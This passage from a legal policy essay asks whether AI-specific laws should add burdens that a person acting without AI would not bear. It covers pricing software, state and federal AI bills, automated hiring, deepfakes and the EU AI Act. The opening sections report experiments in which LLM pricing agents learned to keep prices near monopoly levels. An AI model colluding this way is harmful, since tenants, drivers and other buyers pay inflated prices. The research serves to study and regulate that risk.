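Large language models remove most of this delay. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing companies over 300 periods. Each had instructions to maximise long-run profit, and could see both companies' recent prices and leave notes for itself. The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts, one stressing profit again and the other mentioning that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Prices exceeded the competitive level with both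 prompts, and total profits came close to those of a monopoly with the first.

To find out why, the researchers went back to early points in the runs and replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The model then charged more, by about 5% of a monopoly's markup. Notes about undercutting the competitor lowered prices by about the same amount. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the main experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt. The average price was 1.79, compared with 1.47 under competition and 1.92 under monopoly, so the effect was still present after two years of model improvements.

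Fish and colleagues point out that every merchant in such a market could have acted in good faith. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude with others, it said no.

A more recent paper, *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), shows that high prices are not inevitable. Two agents instructed to value long-run profit charged 22% more than the competitive price. This markup fell to 10% when one agent pursued only immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less data about the other's past prices. It rose to 36% with three sellers, but was 11% with four and 3% with five. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference, because the smaller one followed the larger one's lead.

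Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a harsher market in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. They first paired seven standard learning programs with each other and with copies of themselves. After ten million periods, 25 of the 28 pairings ended near the competitive price. Language models that set a price every period using a full record of past prices could keep prices high when competing with each other. When models revised their pricing plans only occasionally, using summaries of their own profits, prices moved towards the competitive level. A regulator who inspected only the model and the prompt would miss this difference.

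All these markets were simulations. Evidence from real markets is thinner, but *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations that found a similar pattern. Where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. The study concerned older software, so it cannot show what language models would do, but it makes the experimental results harder to dismiss as an artifact of simulation.

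The experiments also weaken Ohlhausen's first reason for tolerance, that no remedy would work. A court can order a company to remove competitors' prices from the data its software uses, though it cannot make an owner forget the price on the sign across the road. Keppo and colleagues' results suggest that restricting data might lower prices. But it might also do harm, because software without data on a rival's lower price could not match it.

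### The laws in California and New York

Two states have passed laws on pricing software, and the laws treat Bob differently. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, prohibits using a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and prohibits anyone who uses or distributes one from coercing others to adopt its prices. The statute defines such an algorithm as any "methodology" that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices, so Bob's notebook might qualify. The law also makes it easier for plaintiffs to get a case started, but it does so for antitrust claims under the state's law in general, whether or not they involve software.

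New York's law, in force since December 2025, applies only to rented homes. It restricts landlords' use of software that gathers data from several owners and recommends what rent to charge, even if the data are public. A landlord may still read other landlords' advertisements and copy their rents. If a human adviser could lawfully do the same reading for several landlords, the law breaks the no-added-burden rule. The law's supporters can answer that no adviser could read every advertisement in the city each morning, but the rule makes no exception for scale.

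Neither law would have much effect on the markets in the experiments. The New York law does not cover petrol stations. The California law would require an agreement or coercion, and there is neither when two sellers' separate programs simply learn from each other's public prices.

### Whether a limit for everyone is enough

A defender of equal treatment can first reply that AI multiplies benefits as well as harms. If each message about gutters also does 12 cents' worth of good, because some readers need the service, then 10 million messages do $1.2 million of good and $1 million of harm. A ban would cost society $250,000 a year, including enforcement. Likewise, the police in *Chatrie* had no leads until they used Google's data. A larger total harm therefore doesn't justify a new rule until legislators have compared it with the benefit. This reply is weaker when the benefits go to one group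 and the harms to another, as when sellers gain from higher prices that tenants or drivers pay.

A second reply is that courts can adjust general standards without a new law. They did so for police surveillance, because the Fourth Amendment prohibits "unreasonable" searches and leaves courts to decide what is reasonable. But Chatrie waited seven years after the robbery for an answer. Courts also have much less room to adjust where the law sets a firm condition, such as the requirement of an agreement in price-fixing cases. To apply the law to programs that independently learn to charge high prices, they would have to drop that requirement, which also protects the owner with the ladder.

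The best reply is to limit the volume or the effect for everyone. US law already has such a limit. Under a 2003 federal statute, sending commercial emails with falsified information about their origin can be a crime if the sender sends more than 100 in a day, 1,000 in thirty days or 10,000 in a year. The statute doesn't mention AI, and a person typing by hand could break it.

A legislature could do the same for the profiles, for example by prohibiting anyone from keeping a searchable file on more than 10,000 strangers without their consent. This ban would cover clerks and software alike, so it would satisfy the equal-treatment principle. Legislators can choose a number more easily than judges can. They would have to prevent a company from dividing a million profiles among a hundred subsidiaries, and they might want to exempt a local history society whose volunteers had spent thirty years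 compiling names.

A limit can target AI without naming it. For example, no human could alone break a law against writing more than 50,000 individual letters a day. A fair test of such a law is whether its supporters would also enforce it against a company that hired enough clerks to exceed the limit. If so, the law addresses the harm, but if they would exempt the clerks, they object to the tool, and the law follows the equal-treatment principle only in its wording.

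General limits are much harder to write for prices. A ban on keeping prices high by watching competitors would cover the owner with the ladder, and a court would have to tell him what to charge. A rule about the data that pricing software may use would not affect him, but it would break the no-added-burden rule, because it would restrict the software while he may look at any sign he likes. Governments can block mergers that leave a market with too few competitors, a general tool that Ohlhausen recommended for human sellers too. In the experiments of Keppo and colleagues, a market with five sellers was almost competitive. Merger control would do less against the programs that Calvano and colleagues tested, which still coordinated well with four sellers, and it would not help a town that has only ever had two petrol stations.

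## Laws that apply only when AI is used

New York's restriction on rent-setting software is one of many recent laws that apply only when somebody uses AI or similar software. The White House wants states to pass fewer of these laws. On March 20, 2026, it recommended that states not "unduly burden" the use of AI for any "activity" that would be "lawful if performed without AI". The recommendation is close to the no-added-burden rule, but it doesn't define "unduly" or "activity".

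The no-added-burden rule would forbid even a compulsory label on a cartoon. The White House's version might allow one, because a small burden may not be undue. US courts use similar language when a state law interferes with trade between states, and they ask whether the burden clearly exceeds the local benefit. If Congress adopted that meaning, judges would have to weigh the benefits of each state's AI law against its burdens, and a law with a good enough purpose could survive. If "unduly" instead meant "more than the same activity bears without AI", hardly any AI-specific duty would survive.

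Whether an activity is lawful depends on how we describe it. An employer may reject a job applicant, but not because of the applicant's race. Suppose a state requires every employer that uses AI in hiring to test the software for racial bias. If we describe the activity as choosing staff, it is lawful and the test burdens it. If we describe it as choosing staff by a method that may discriminate, nobody knows whether it is lawful until somebody tests the software. Colorado's AI Act raises this problem, and Kraus suggests that the White House may have had that act in mind.

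The recommendation restrains only the states. The same document asks Congress to require age checks and features that reduce the risk of self-harm in AI services that minors are likely to use. It also asks Congress to establish "regulatory sandboxes", which usually suspend some rules for companies testing a new product. A sandbox open only to AI would break the no-exemption rule if competitors without AI still had to obey the suspended rules. The White House therefore wants Congress, not the states, to decide where to depart from the equal-treatment principle.

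The first of the framework's two companion limits would stop states from regulating AI development, which the White House considers inherently interstate and important to foreign policy and national security. As with the imagined ban on agents that copy themselves, there is no human act to compare, so equal treatment gives no reason for or against this limit.

The second would stop states from penalising developers for "a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". This may give developers more protection than equal treatment would. In many US states, somebody injured by a drunk driver can sue the bar that kept serving the driver, and a gun dealer who knowingly sells to a straw buyer commits a crime. If a state could hold those suppliers responsible but not a developer that knowingly helped a fraudster, the developer would be exempt because it supplied AI. The framework would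 let states enforce "laws of general applicability" against developers, which might avoid this result. But it does not specify which clause prevails when a general law holds suppliers liable for what their customers do.

### What counts as a generally applicable law

Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, found very little agreement among experts about what "generally applicable" means. He could say only that such a law does not single out AI. California's SB 53 is therefore probably not generally applicable, since it places duties specifically on AI companies. Tennessee's ELVIS Act is harder to classify. It prohibits copying a musician's voice without permission by any technological means, but legislators passed it in 2024 because AI had made such copies much better. Bullock found little guidance in court decisions, and he expects courts to disagree.

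The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, defends relying on general laws that address harms instead of technologies. It accepts that states may need to update these laws, and proposes that Congress clarify that amending an existing law to cover violations by AI does not make regulating AI the law's "primary purpose". This proposal matters for a fraud statute that mentions AI.

| What the state law provides | Is it generally applicable? | Does it burden conduct that is lawful without AI? |
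|---|---|---|
| Nobody may obtain money by deception | Yes | No |
| Nobody may obtain money by deception, including deception with AI | Yes on Cato's proposal, otherwise disputed | No |
| Nobody may obtain money by deceiving people with AI | Probably not | No |
| Nobody may sell voice-cloning software without checking the buyer's identity | No | Yes |

If a court asked only whether a statute singles out AI, it could strike down the third law, even though that law forbids nothing that was lawful before. The question in the last column is the better test because it identifies the laws that take away a freedom people have without AI.

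Kraus points out that under the narrower reading, a state could keep enforcing its general ban on sexual images of children, including images made with AI, but might lose a law written for chatbots that talk to teenagers. Losing such a law would conflict somewhat with President Trump's earlier executive order, which told officials not to propose overriding otherwise lawful state AI laws that protect children.

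### The 2025 moratorium and the right to compute

Congress considered a form of equal treatment a year before the framework. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) describes a provision that the House of Representatives passed on May 22, 2025, as part of a budget bill. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. A state requirement could have survived if it applied in the same way to "non-AI systems" that perform comparable functions.

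That exception compared AI with another system, whereas the equal-treatment principle compares a person who uses AI with one who doesn't. If a state required bias tests for every program that sorts job applications, it would treat an AI model like an old keyword filter, but a recruiter who sorted the applications by hand would have no such duty. Frazier and Thierer similarly advise states worried about discrimination in lending to strengthen the law for all automated systems without mentioning AI. Such a law would satisfy technology neutrality but still break the no-added-burden rule.

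Bullock (2025) recounts in *AI Federalism* that supporters of the proposed restriction on state AI regulation shortened it from ten years to five and added an exception for generally applicable laws, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. He asks readers to imagine a similar restriction on state regulation of electricity in its early years. The federal government would have had to license electricians, because states could not have required a licence that applies only to people who work with electricity.

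This is a good objection to both the moratorium and the no-added-burden rule. People may light their homes with candles without a licence, but in most US states an electrician needs one to wire a house for lamps. Few people object, because bad wiring can start a fire years later and the householder cannot see it inside the wall. A defender of the rule could reply that wiring a house is a different act from lighting a candle. But then using a model to rank job applicants could also be a different act from reading their applications, and the rule would protect very little.

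Some states have limited their own power to restrict computing. Montana's Right to Compute Act, which became law in 2025, allows the state government to restrict the use of computers "for lawful purposes" only where this is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. The White House's wording protects users better in one respect, because it asks whether the activity would be lawful without AI. Under Montana's wording, if the legislature made an activity illegal only when people did it with AI, the state could argue that the purpose was no longer lawful. Montana's act also requires anyone who lets AI control critical infrastructure to develop a risk management policy, a duty that applies only when AI is used.

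### Federal bills in 2026

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which adopted only the White House's limit on regulating development. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model for three years, but not laws on use or deployment. States could therefore have continued to burden people who used AI for lawful activities. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, still called the draft's preemption of state laws a "generational mistake".

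Commentators disagreed about how much state law the draft would displace. *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* (Chilson, 2026) responds to Bullock's analysis, which called the draft's preemption "sweeping". Bullock expected courts to look at what a state law does in practice, so a law about chatbots might be preempted if companies could comply only by retraining their models. Chilson objects that Bullock wrote about "AI development" where the draft said "AI model development". The draft defined a model as the set of numbers that training produces, and it expressly preserved state laws about what happens once somebody deploys the model. On Chilson's reading, most of Colorado's law on automated decisions would survive, because most companies that build hiring software do not train the underlying models.

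Chilson has the better reading of the text, but Bullock's concern is still reasonable for the few duties that a company can't meet by changing its filters, interface or instructions to the model. Chilson himself accepts that the draft would probably reach some state laws, such as California's requirement to document training data.

Obernolte and others introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would set national standards for the most advanced models, partly to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-September, none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Senate negotiators were then working on a bill that would override state AI laws, but they had not published any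 text (Stan, *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, 2026).

By December 4, the leading bills had moved away from preemption. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would displace stronger state laws. Congress has passed none of them, so the White House's rule about lawful activity remains a recommendation. The bills would add duties specific to AI.

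### Automated hiring and lending in Colorado

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 applied to businesses that used AI for important decisions about people, in fields such as hiring, lending, housing and health care. The Act would have required them to assess the system's impact every year and run a programme to manage the risk of discrimination. Anyone who made the same decisions without AI had to obey anti-discrimination law but, as Kraus notes, had none of these duties.

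The act never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it on April 9, 2026, and two weeks later the US Justice Department intervened on xAI's side. According to an article on the Washington Legal Foundation's blog, Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked enforcement three days later. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, describes the ruling as a temporary restraining order, which keeps things as they are while a case continues. Since the state had already agreed to wait, the order is little evidence of whether the Constitution permits AI-specific duties.

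Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for the Colorado AI Act on May 14. The new law drops the impact assessments, the risk programmes and a duty of reasonable care, according to the law firm Davis Polk, and focuses on telling people about automated decisions. It should take effect on January 1, 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that xAI's lawsuit could delay it. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a federal proposal in July still singled out Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which the state had already repealed.

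Suppose a warehouse in Denver receives 400 applications for one job and uses software to rank them. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), it must tell applicants that it uses the software. Within thirty days of rejecting someone, it must explain in plain language the decision and the software's part in it. The applicant can then ask how to correct inaccurate personal data and can request a review by a trained person with authority to change the decision, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The warehouse must also keep records for three years. The bill would require none of this if a manager had sorted the applications by hand.

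The law covers any technology, whether or not it counts as AI, that uses computation to produce a score, ranking or similar output about a person, if that output materially influences an important decision. It exempts calculators, spell-checkers and simple spreadsheets that a person has to analyse. So it treats different kinds of decision software alike but still breaks the no-added-burden rule, because it gives managers who use the software duties that managers who work on paper do not have.

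The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal statute, already requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a model made the decision. Under Colorado's law, a lender can use that federal notice if it adds what the state requires, for instance with a brief statement that it used an automated system. The new burden is therefore much smaller for lenders than for employers, who otherwise generally don't have to tell unsuccessful applicants anything.

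Enforcement will be fairly mild. Businesses get 60 days to fix a problem before the state acts, and the law creates no new private lawsuits, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. The law does, however, clarify who is at fault in existing kinds of discrimination case. It also bars a business from using a contract to pass the cost of its own discriminatory use of the technology to somebody else, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

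Businesses still object. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asks for at least twelve months to comply once the rules are final. The attorney general has offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw replies that this statement is not binding. The complaint about timing is fair, but it would apply to any new regulation.

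### Whether automated hiring needs extra duties

*Mobley v. Workday* centres on the argument that one piece of software can repeat an error across many employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's software to screen applicants. He says all of them rejected him, once at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He alleges that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says its customers control their own hiring.

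In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let much of the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. She refused to draw an "artificial distinction between software decisionmakers and human decisionmakers". Her ruling applied the no-exemption rule, since a recruitment agency that screened applicants for many employers could also be their agent. In May 2025 she allowed Mobley to proceed with the age claim on behalf of other applicants aged forty and over. Neither ruling found that the software had discriminated.

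A shared error can lead every employer to reject the same good applicant. Suppose three employers each use a different recruiter, and each recruiter has a separate 20% chance of wrongly rejecting her. The chance that all three reject her is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If all three use the same software with the same settings and the same 20% error rate, they make the same mistake together, so the chance rises to 20%, even though no single employer has become less fair. This example exaggerates the effect because real employers choose different settings, and because human recruiters often share the same prejudices.

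Supporters of extra duties also argue that nobody can tell why a model rejected an applicant, but human bias is hard to see too. To measure it, Bertrand and Mullainathan had to send employers almost 5,000 invented applications for their study *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). Applications with names that sounded white received about 50% more replies than equivalent ones with names that sounded Black. A rejected applicant could not have discovered this from her own rejection, and a recruiter asked for reasons might have given the wrong ones while believing them.

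Software may be easier to test than a recruiter, because a company can submit the same application under two names and compare the scores. Applicants usually can't run this test, because only the employer and the software company have access to the system and its records. That is an argument for keeping records and telling applicants which software an employer used. It is a weaker argument for written explanations, since a model's explanation of a score may be no more accurate than a recruiter's.

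Opponents reply that discrimination is already illegal. In the US, plaintiffs can sometimes challenge a practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group, even if nobody intended it, unless the employer can justify the practice. They don't have to prove how the software reached its decisions. But they need figures about other applicants, and someone who has been rejected once has no reason to ask for them. A notice about the software could show forty rejected applicants that the same program was used on all their applications, though it would not prove discrimination.

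The best-known experiment with AI disclosure duties has been disappointing. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an annual bias audit and notify applicants. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18 and notices from 13. The law covers only tools that largely replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do, so it may not have applied to some of the employers that posted nothing. The study shows how easily such a law can fail to produce information, but it did not test whether that information would reduce discrimination.

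I think requiring records and notice is justified when one system screens applicants for many employers. A legislature could impose the same duties on human recruitment agencies of that size, which would satisfy the equal-treatment principle. For explanations, the lending rule is a better model than Colorado's. If applicants deserve to know why an employer rejected them, they deserve it whether a person or an AI made the decision. Large employers would object to the cost of writing 399 letters, but software has reduced that too.

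### Election deepfakes

US constitutional law already protects some speech made with AI much as the equal-treatment principle would. In 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement, using an AI copy of her voice. California then passed AB 2839, which prohibited distributing certain deceptive digital content about candidates and elections, in most cases during the 120 days before a vote. Parody was legal only if it carried a label in text as large as the largest other text in the video. Kohls said the label would have filled his whole screen.

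In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025. He recognised the danger of deepfakes but held that the law restricted too much protected speech. He also noted that defamation, privacy and copyright law already provided remedies. This is the argument for relying on general law, which would benefit the walrus cartoonist. A second California law, AB 2655, required large online platforms to remove or label such content. Mendez struck it down because Section 230 protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

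Minnesota's law conflicts with equal treatment more directly. The law criminalizes spreading a deepfake of someone without their consent shortly before an election, with the aim of hurting a candidate or influencing the result. A recording counts as a deepfake only if it depends substantially on "technical means" rather than on another person's ability to impersonate the victim. A skilled impressionist could therefore publish a fake recording of a candidate the night before the vote without breaking this law, while someone who made an identical recording with AI could go to jail. X Corp., which owns the social network X, challenged the statute in April 2025 in *X Corp. v. Ellison* under the First Amendment and Section 230.

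Minnesota could defend the distinction by arguing that anyone can use voice-cloning software, whereas few people can imitate a candidate well enough to fool voters. This is the argument about scale again, and it is a good reason to worry more about AI. But it doesn't justify punishing the AI user and not the comedian who tells the same lie just as convincingly.

The First Amendment and the equal-treatment principle only partly overlap. A law against every false statement about a candidate, whether or not AI was used, would satisfy the principle, but US courts would almost certainly strike it down. The courts might uphold a law requiring a small, factual label on AI-made advertisements, although the no-added-burden rule would exclude it. The Constitution limits what the government may do to speakers in general, and it protects people who use AI because they are speakers.

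### Sexual deepfakes

Legislators have met less resistance over sexual images. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate pictures of an identifiable person without consent, subject to certain conditions. It covers real photographs and realistic forgeries made with AI or "any other computer-generated or technological means", so it applies equally to somebody who pastes a colleague's face onto a naked body with ordinary editing software and somebody who uses an image model. Online platforms must remove such pictures within 48 hours of a valid request.

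The act largely follows the equal-treatment principle, although AI was a main reason for passing it. The maximum sentence for publishing a picture of an adult is two years, whether the picture is real or forged. The maximum for threatening to publish one, however, is two years if the picture is real and eighteen months if it is forged.

The European Union has banned AI "nudification" apps, which make pictures of clothed people look naked. The ban, which began to apply on December 2, 2026, also covers AI-generated sexual abuse material involving children. Because it is part of the AI Act, it does not cover someone who offers to do the same work by hand with a photo editor.

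The closest human equivalent of such an app is a studio that retouches pictures of strangers on request without asking whether they have agreed. The ban adds little if a country already prohibits that studio, but if the studio is legal, the ban breaks the no-added-burden rule, though allowing the app would be a strange response. A ban on offering the service by any method would protect the same people and treat the app and the studio alike. Still, the EU's approach can stop an app before thousands of people have used it, whereas a law against publication usually helps a victim only after the picture exists.

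### The EU AI Act

The rest of the AI Act departs from equal treatment more systematically. It prohibits some uses of AI and attaches duties to many others, depending on the field. Its "high-risk" list includes recruitment, credit scoring, education, access to public benefits, policing and border control. A supplier of software that ranks job applicants will have to manage risks, check its data, keep technical records and design the software so that people can oversee it. The employer will have to assign somebody competent to oversee the software and tell applicants about it. A recruiter who ranks the same applicants from memory will have none of these duties.

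The EU's choice to impose duties on AI only in certain fields is easier to defend than a single rule for all AI, because a bad credit score can deprive someone of a home, while a bad film recommendation wastes an evening. But a human loan officer's bad decision can also deprive someone of a home, so the field alone doesn't explain why only AI should trigger the duties. Defending them requires showing that AI adds a danger that the ordinary law of the field doesn't control, such as the same error being repeated by every lender that uses the same system.

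The act partly avoids the problem that Dickinson found in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, whose reach grows as computers become ordinary. Even in a listed field, software that performs only a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories, can escape the high-risk duties if it doesn't build profiles of people. An employer who uses AI to correct the spelling in a rejection letter can therefore escape duties that apply to one who uses it to decide whom to reject.

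These duties do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027, for systems in the listed fields and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. But an employer in Paris that lets software reject applicants must already obey the EU's older data protection regulation. It restricts important decisions that software makes about people without human involvement, and it usually entitles those people to ask for a person to intervene. This rule applies whether the employer uses a large language model or a formula from 1995.
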